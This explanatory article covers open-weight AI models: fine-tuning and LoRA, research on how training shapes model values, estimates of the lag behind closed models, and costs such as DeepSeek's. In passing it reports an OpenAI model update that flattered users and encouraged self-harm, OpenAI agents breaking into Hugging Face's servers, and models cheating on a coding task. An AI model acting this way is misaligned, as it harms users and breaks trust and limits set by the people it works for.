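# Open-weight AI models, their distance from the closed frontier, and the replacement of a model's values by fine-tuning

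## Open weights, fine-tuning and what a model's values are

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known examples are large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. They include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers run by their developer or a licensed host, and the public can use them only through a service. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further and so change how it behaves. Much of the dispute over whether companies should release strong models with open weights concerns how far such changes can go and what they cost.

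### What a release contains and what it gives up

A language model is a network of small computing units arranged in layers, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between units. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. A model's knowledge, skills and manner are spread across all its weights, so anyone with the weights file and a fairly short program can run the model on any computer with enough memory.

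Journalists often call open-weight models open source. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), for instance, describes Kimi as both. But weights alone do not meet the Open Source AI Definition published by the Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Meta's Llama models come without training code and under a restrictive licence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, comes with its data and code. The definition accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, which *Reimagining Open Source and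 Openness in AI* (2026) lists as a contested point. Someone who holds an open-weight model can change it by retraining but cannot rebuild it, and will have trouble finding out where a given trait came from.

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the developer's own service. The developer runs the training, can inspect the data and keeps the resulting model on its own machines.

The developer of a closed model can monitor it for misuse, correct it for all users at once, and withdraw it. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up all three abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside evaluators found that the April update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous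 version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can release the weights with filters that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can leave the filters out.

The loss of control is a matter of degree. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users but not people who already have a copy. The NTIA, a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, noted that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, where a take-down request is more effective. Some users want the lack of oversight, because a hospital or a bank that runs a model itself does not have to send its records to anyone. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had another reason to use open-weight models in 2026, after OpenAI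 agents broke into its servers. CBS News reported that it used them in the investigation because the guardrails of the advanced closed models blocked the reverse engineering it needed.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a model in two long stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and it accounts for much of the cost of a leading system, which is now hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

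Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. The developer then supplies pairs of answers, with one marked as better, and preference training makes answers like the better one more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct solutions to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

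Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. A strong version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that post-training merely brings to the surface what the model has already learned. Its best-known support is a finding of 2023 that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good follower of instructions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the idea a measurable form. They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ and given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that level:

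C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program includes any data or extra weights it needs. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program sets an upper bound on it. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. With three models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, were enough for strong results on some of these tasks. Models fresh from pre-training could also reach strong results, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut the length needed by several orders of magnitude.

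Skills fit the hypothesis less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training made models better at using new knowledge. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Later work tends to support them, since developers now get more of their gains from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Reasoning skill seems to come from both pre-training and post-training.

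Models learn to refuse certain requests mainly during post-training, and these refusals seem to be shallow. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes adding only the shallow part of the post-training change to a base model. This was enough to produce safe and non-toxic answers, but a gap remained on school mathematics and truthfulness. In the informal post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team narrowed the source down to supervised fine-tuning, one stage of post-training. The team applied only this stage to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models had very similar rates of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a coding task to the finished products. The team cautions against generalizing this result to other model families.

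### Values as a pattern in behaviour

A model's "values" are the stable pattern in what it favours, declines and prioritises, as seen in its behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the model believes or cares about anything. Researchers have no agreed test for inner conviction in a model, but for most purposes they don't need one, because a person who asks a model about immigration gets the same answer whether or not any conviction lies behind it.

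*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. The researchers asked a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. They repeated the measurement at intervals during the post-training of small Llama and Qwen models and found that the models' values shifted early and fast. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the neutral share of one model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points, although neither dataset's makers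 set out to teach a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training afterwards changes a model's values little. This is only roughly true, since their figures include a rise of 27 points in support for climate action under one algorithm. They argue persuasively that the changes are usually small because the better and worse answers in the usual datasets differ in style but hardly ever in stance. When they built pairs of answers with opposite stances, some of the same algorithms did shift the model's values.

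They did not test pre-training, but other work finds traces of it in models' values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers during preference training, favoured words of agency if they were built on Llama and words of communion if they were built on Gemma. The base models already had the same preferences. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it studied already encoded five kinds of moral concern as separate directions in their internal activity, and that post-training selectively altered these directions. This is limited evidence about values, because a model can distinguish disloyalty from cruelty without giving priority to avoiding either.

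In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten dimensions from the psychology of human values. They found that a model's answers vary widely with small changes of wording, but around a stable centre. A single startling reply is therefore poor evidence about a model's values, and anyone who claims to have changed them needs to test the model before and after with many prompts, each asked repeatedly.

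Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that standard tuning fails to overwrite these preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the quick shifts in *Value Drifts*. Part of their evidence is an emoji-prediction test in which two models repeated the same wrong answers, which shows persistent errors rather than persistent values. Despite their claim, they recommend training the weights further where prompt instructions don't work.

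### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data. It uses the same techniques as post-training, and anyone who can alter the weights can do it. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it needs a lot of memory because the computer must store each weight along with several running quantities for it. For GPT-3, the total was 1.2 terabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, which has become very common. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The original weights stay fixed, and training affects only a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, a table of numbers with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

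W' = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the addition. The rank r is a small number that the user chooses. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Training then adjusts A and B but does not change W.

A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, B has 8,192 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 8,192, so LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of the original. The product BA is still 8,192 by 8,192, so training can shift every weight in the matrix, but not independently, because every change has to be a combination of the same 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task rarely needs more than this, and on the language tasks they tried, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

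For GPT-3, LoRA cut memory use in training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one set-up, the file that stored the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can merge the changes stored in this file into the model's weights without slowing the model, subtract them to recover the original, and share the file with others who have the same model. LoRA still requires loading the whole model, so the cost of retraining the largest open-weight models depends heavily on the hardware that can hold them.

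### Three different changes to a model

"Retraining a model's values" can refer to three different results, and success at one is not evidence of success at another. The first is removing refusals, so that the model answers requests it used to decline. It may otherwise be unchanged, with the same views on taxation and the same readiness to admit a mistake. The second is changing the model's opinions on chosen subjects, as when a company wants a different account of one government's history and leaves the rest alone. The third and most ambitious is replacing the model's whole pattern of priorities, meaning how it weighs honesty against loyalty, or a user's wishes against harm to others, in situations that nobody wrote training examples for.

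An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, shows how the second differs from the third. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They used some of these questions to make training sets in which one group's answers made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples, and held back the other questions. On the subjects covered in training, the mix of examples controlled the models' answers almost completely. Versions of one 8-billion-parameter model ranged from never giving the Democratic majority's answer to giving it 99% of the time, counting only answers that matched one group or the other. The models generally leaned more strongly than their training data.

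Answers to the held-back questions moved in the same direction, but less, and making the training set more one-sided than about 70 to 30 added hardly anything. This was an easy test of whether opinions spread to new questions, because the held-back questions came from the same surveys and concerned the same division between groups. These were also base models, so the fine-tuning did not have to overcome a developer's post-training. When Liu and colleagues retrained models that already had a lean, a second round of supervised fine-tuning could cancel the lean however strong it was, whereas preference training left much of it in place unless the new data clearly favoured the other side.

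### The claim in three parts

The dispute over open weights is about whether open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, whether retraining them is cheap, and whether retraining can install any values. People tend to accept or reject all three claims together, though each can be true or false on its own. If open models fell years behind, retraining them could still be cheap, but it would matter less. By most 2026 measures, they trail by months. Retraining could also be cheap but only remove refusals. Or a developer with enough data and patience might be able to replace all of a model's priorities, but at a price that deters everyone else.

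The parts also need different evidence. Capability can be judged from test scores and dates, and cost from the hardware, data and skilled labour required. The part about values is the hardest to establish, because "any values" includes priorities that nobody has yet tried to train. Testing it requires checking how a retrained model behaves on subjects its new training didn't cover, and whether it can still do the work it did before.

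## From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and how the lag is measured

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near the closed frontier, though it was still far behind. It scored 39.9 out of 100 on a composite of four tests from that period, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By the autumn of 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was within three points of the best closed model on a widely used index.

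People usually express this distance as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread is real, since open models are closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others, but much of it comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

### The main releases

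Meta passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's level in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86 on the SemiAnalysis composite. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier, scored clearly higher on that composite, at 95.5. But the two were nearly level, at 128.4 and 128.1, in the October 2025 table of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model.

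In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1 on the composite, about the same as GPT-4o. By then OpenAI had opened a new lead with o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek followed on 20 January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and stock markets fell sharply. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12.1 points behind o1 on a harder set of tests. The equivalent gap between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had been 35.8 points.

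Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and for the next year or more the most discussed open models came from China. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all followed in late April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro 54 points each on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines a changing set of evaluations, and gives GPT-5.5, the leading closed model, 60.

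Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models at Ai2, ranked Moonshot third among all developers in his newsletter Interconnects, well above Google DeepMind. *On Kimi K3*, a long review from the same month, however, puts the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and notes that its preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

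GLM-5.3 was out by August. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn and scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it was announced. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53. The programmer Simon Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and said he could recall no earlier open-weight model, published or promised, that had ranked so high. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which became the strongest open-weight model from an American company.

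### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest way to turn scores into a lag is the threshold method. Take a benchmark and choose a score s. A clock starts on the day a closed model first reaches s and stops on the day an open-weight model first does:

lag(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s)

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it passed thresholds on several benchmarks that no model had passed before. R1 passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

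A single pair of models is weak evidence, so the usual practice is to repeat the comparison for many scores on many tests. A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set thresholds at every five percentage points on most of them and produced about 110 usable measurements. The main difficulty was that hardly any benchmark covers every important model. If the testers skipped the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag is too long. The analysts therefore kept a measurement only if the two recorded models were plausibly the first open and first closed models to cross the threshold. This step involved a fair amount of discretion. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements, and the analysts overruled it in several cases where they thought it too strict.

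Luck also makes the lag look somewhat longer than it is. The first model to reach a given benchmark score has often scored higher than it usually would, and because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky early result.

A single release can produce several measurements of the lag, and they can differ. When Kimi K2.5 became the first open model to pass certain scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract puzzles, one of the resulting measurements was about ten months. That was the time since closed models had first passed a low score that no tested open model had reached before K2.5. K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind.

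### Looking back and looking forward

The 130-day lag between o1-preview and R1 can be assigned to either model's release date. Assigning it to January 2025, when R1 came out, gives a backward-looking measure of how old the closed equivalent of today's best open model is. Assigning it to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, gives a forward-looking measure of how long open models will take to match what closed models have just achieved.

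Most people want the forward-looking number. A hospital network, for example, may need to know when anyone with a few servers will have the newest hacking abilities. But nobody can calculate this number for the current frontier, because open models have not matched it yet. Calculating it for the recent past is also risky. If an analyst averages only the closed models that have already been matched, the average leaves out those that take longest to match and comes out too short. The backward-looking number avoids this problem, so nearly all published estimates use it.

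Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the backward-looking lag in days using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a version of the company's scoring that stays the same over time. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights.

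By 3 December, when Raschka wrote, the same model with the same score was 93 days behind. Nothing about Kimi had changed, but 29 days had passed without a better open model. More formally, if O(t) is the best open score available on date t and C(u) the best closed score available on date u, the lag on date t is

L(t) = t − min { u : C(u) ≥ O(t) }

The term on the right doesn't change until someone releases a better open model, so L grows by one day every day and then drops, producing a sawtooth graph. An estimate made on the morning of a big release therefore catches L at a low point, while a yearly average falls somewhere between the lows and the peaks. Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December, 31 points above Kimi, and the forward-looking lag for that score was still growing because no open model had matched it.

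Raschka's other release-day figures are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Even these figures depend on the choice of index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points above Fable 5.1 on the ordinary Artificial Analysis index, so a lag based on that index would be counted from a later closed model and would be less than 64 days.

### Estimates of general capability

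Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were behind by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the ECI, from January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day, the 2026 calculation takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores each time. An open model counts as having plausibly caught up with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples. This test is generous, because an open model can lose in 95% of the resamples and still pass. When Epoch required the open model's score to be actually higher, the average lag rose from four months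 to six.

Kimi K2.5's measured lag depends on whether a small difference in scores counts as a lead. In Epoch's table, K2.5 scores 148.2, between Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, at 147.4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, at 150.0. Going by the scores alone, the frontier passed K2.5's level when GPT-5 came out, 173 days before K2.5's release. But GPT-5's lead of less than two points is well within the uncertainty of both scores. If the two models are treated as tied, the lag is 70 days, counted from 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 153.5.

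The average gap in points makes open models look further behind than the four-month lag does. Epoch compares the gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is probably a better single figure from Epoch's data for early 2026 than four, at least if "caught up" means that the open model is as good.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks gave a higher figure for the lag on some tests. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers withhold. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards. The two sets share no benchmarks, so finding the same trend in both is some evidence that it is real.

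Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes a different kind of data, from the research nonprofit METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also estimated that the task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Together these give the ratio between the task lengths that the two groups can handle on a given day:

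2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

So when the best closed model manages tasks of twelve hours, the best open one manages about seven. A lag in months can mislead, though. If closed models began to double their task length every four months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the same formula would put the ratio of closed to open task length at more than 2. *On Kimi K3* makes this point informally, saying that open models are fewer months behind than they were but that more happens in a month.

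Mozilla estimates that the doubling time for open models is 3.9 months, considerably shorter than for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. It would be unwise to rely on this projection, because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's and says the gap resets with every release cycle. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

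### Estimates for cyber tasks

Governments have paid particular attention to cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

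One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to problems for security experts with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. In the network it describes in most detail, a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

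AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The tests also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Losing track of a plan would be a problem on any long task, and it could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of test.

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal evaluations. Four to seven months is a clear improvement, and if anything AISI's set-up slightly underrates open models, because its staff made no special effort to get the most out of them. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever measured. Open models could stay close behind the slower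 progress before April and still take much longer to match those jumps.

Later evidence on this is mixed. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and had reason to stress the danger of an open rival. Matching one ability is also a lower bar than matching overall performance. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared overall scores on a cyber version of the ECI. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

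The firm Lyptus Research had found a similar lag in the spring, using 291 tasks and METR's approach. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Since 2024, the length of the cyber tasks the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long as the closed ones.

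| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
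| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 releases | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Cyber task lengths | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about public tests. If a developer trains a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, the model will do better on the benchmark than on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. All developers do this to some extent, but the developers of open models seem to do it more, perhaps because they have fewer paying customers to tell them what matters. This would explain why their models do worse on private tests. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert,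 2026) reports that users complained of this gap between benchmarks and real work in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Lambert is one of the best-known advocates of open models, so his scepticism deserves some weight. Similarly, the staff of SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may beat it on their own composite.

Mozilla's comparison of individual tests shows the same pattern. K3 was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a popular public test of command-line work. But on GDPval-AA v2, which tests professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the standard Elo formula means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Open models can also struggle with new types of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months.

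Private tests have distortions too, and these tend to make the lag look longer. To keep their questions secret, testers avoid Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the models and promise to keep no data. Some of these hosts run the models with small faults that lower the scores and are hard to detect. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have had to send their semi-private questions to closed models through the developers' services. If this raised closed models' scores, it also made them appear to reach each level of ability earlier than they did. The real lag on unfamiliar work is therefore probably longer than four to six months, but eight to ten may be too high.

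Counting the time before release, by contrast, would make the lag longer. Every estimate here starts from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in full 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 after another 114 days. If the gap was as long for Fable 5.1, Moonshot would have been almost six months behind Anthropic on 4 November rather than 64 days. The public release date is the right starting point for comparing what people can download with what they can rent, but not for measuring how far one company's research is behind another's.

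The lag also depends on the hardware available to run the model. Most comparisons use the largest open models on commercial servers, often at settings that make the model reason for as long as possible. In Mozilla's figures for smaller hardware, which Tom's Hardware highlights, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. In April 2026 the best open models had been only 6 points behind GPT-5.5, so people who can afford just one server are much further behind than the usual estimates suggest.

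### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. They divide the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning (from o1-preview) and agentic work (from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025), in which models carry out long tasks with tools. Each era begins when a closed developer makes a research advance and pulls ahead. Other developers work out what it did, partly by training on its model's outputs, and the gap shrinks until the next advance. Cloutier and colleagues use a new set of tests for each era because the old ones soon become too easy to separate the best models.

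They then argue that each cycle is shorter than the last. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. They overstate this when they call it a remarkably consistent halving of the time needed. There are only three eras, and someone had to choose where each begins, which model opened it and which tests count. The drop from 8.5 months to 6 is also less than a third. The standard is also low, because an open model only has to match the closed model that started the era, and by April 2026 Opus 4.5 was no longer the best closed model.

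SemiAnalysis's figure of 8.5 months also differs from the 130 days that the threshold method gives for the same pair of companies. By the threshold method, R1 caught up with o1-preview in January 2025, on the scores that both had passed. By the SemiAnalysis composite, R1 was still 12.1 points behind then, and its May update closed the gap.

Other series differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies a backward-looking method to the Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024 and falling to between two and three and a half months by the summer of 2026. The two dates are less than four weeks apart, but the long lag is that of DeepSeek V3, which reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, and the short one is that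 of R1. The gap therefore appears to close if the trend line starts at V3 and to widen if it starts at R1.

Raschka's figures cover about two and a half years on one scale and show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. R1 and Kimi K3, released between them, were further behind than both. The rise in Epoch's average from three months to four is also not good evidence of a widening gap, because the first figure covers almost three years and the second covers five months, and changing the statistical test alone can move the second by two months.

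The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from AISI, which tested successive models on the same tasks and found a shorter lag for the later ones. This evidence covers only cyber tasks. Epoch's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 does not suggest that the lag kept shrinking, though the two institutes use different measures. Mozilla's figure of 5 ECI points on 1 September, down from Epoch's average of 8 for the spring, also fits a closing gap. But it covers a single day, a few weeks after several strong Chinese releases, when one would expect a small gap.

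On balance, the record fits a cycle in which the lag shrinks and grows better than it fits a steady decline. Evidence that the gap is closing would have to show the lag getting shorter over several cycles, both on release days and between them, on tests that developers had not trained towards, and nobody has yet produced it.

Predictions that the gap would widen have not done well either. In September 2026, a Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI* accepted that the gap was narrowing for the moment. But it placed Kimi K3 a full generation behind Fable 5 and warned that the next GPT might increase the distance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and within weeks Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points above it on the Artificial Analysis index. A month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fable 5.2 was well ahead again.

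Lambert had estimated in February that the lag was holding steady at about six months, and he thought it most likely to stay between six and nine. He was surprised that it had not grown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power than the companies behind the best open models and can spend far more on data, yet these advantages seemed to give them only a fairly small lead.

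## How developers with a tenth of the compute stay close

DeepSeek says that training V3, its December 2024 model, cost $5.576 million. The figure is probably accurate, but it covers only the final training run, and developers generally spend more on earlier experiments than on the final run. Any explanation of how companies with far less computing power than Anthropic or OpenAI stay within months of them therefore has to cover how they save on both.

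### What the published cost covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The processors were H800s, which Nvidia made for sale in China as a weaker version of the H100. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same method for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3's base model.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
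|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1 needed the first two stages of V3's training but not V3's post-training, so R1 cost about $5.86 million in total. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the processor time for V3 and about 5% for R1. V3's total, including the $10,000 for post-training, leaves out the cost of a model from the R1 series that DeepSeek used to help train V3.

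The V3 report says that the published total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, and it counts the hardware only as rent for the hours of the final run. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 processors in less than two months. A year's rent on those processors at the same rate would be about $36 million, more than six times the published total.

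The R1 paper describes some of the work not included in the $294,000 figure for R1. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, saw no useful improvement, and then moved to larger ones. It also tried rewarding each step of a solution instead of the final answer, and a search method like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough to keep. It ran preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older processors.

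The figure for the final run itself stands up well. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (its active parameters), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per active parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

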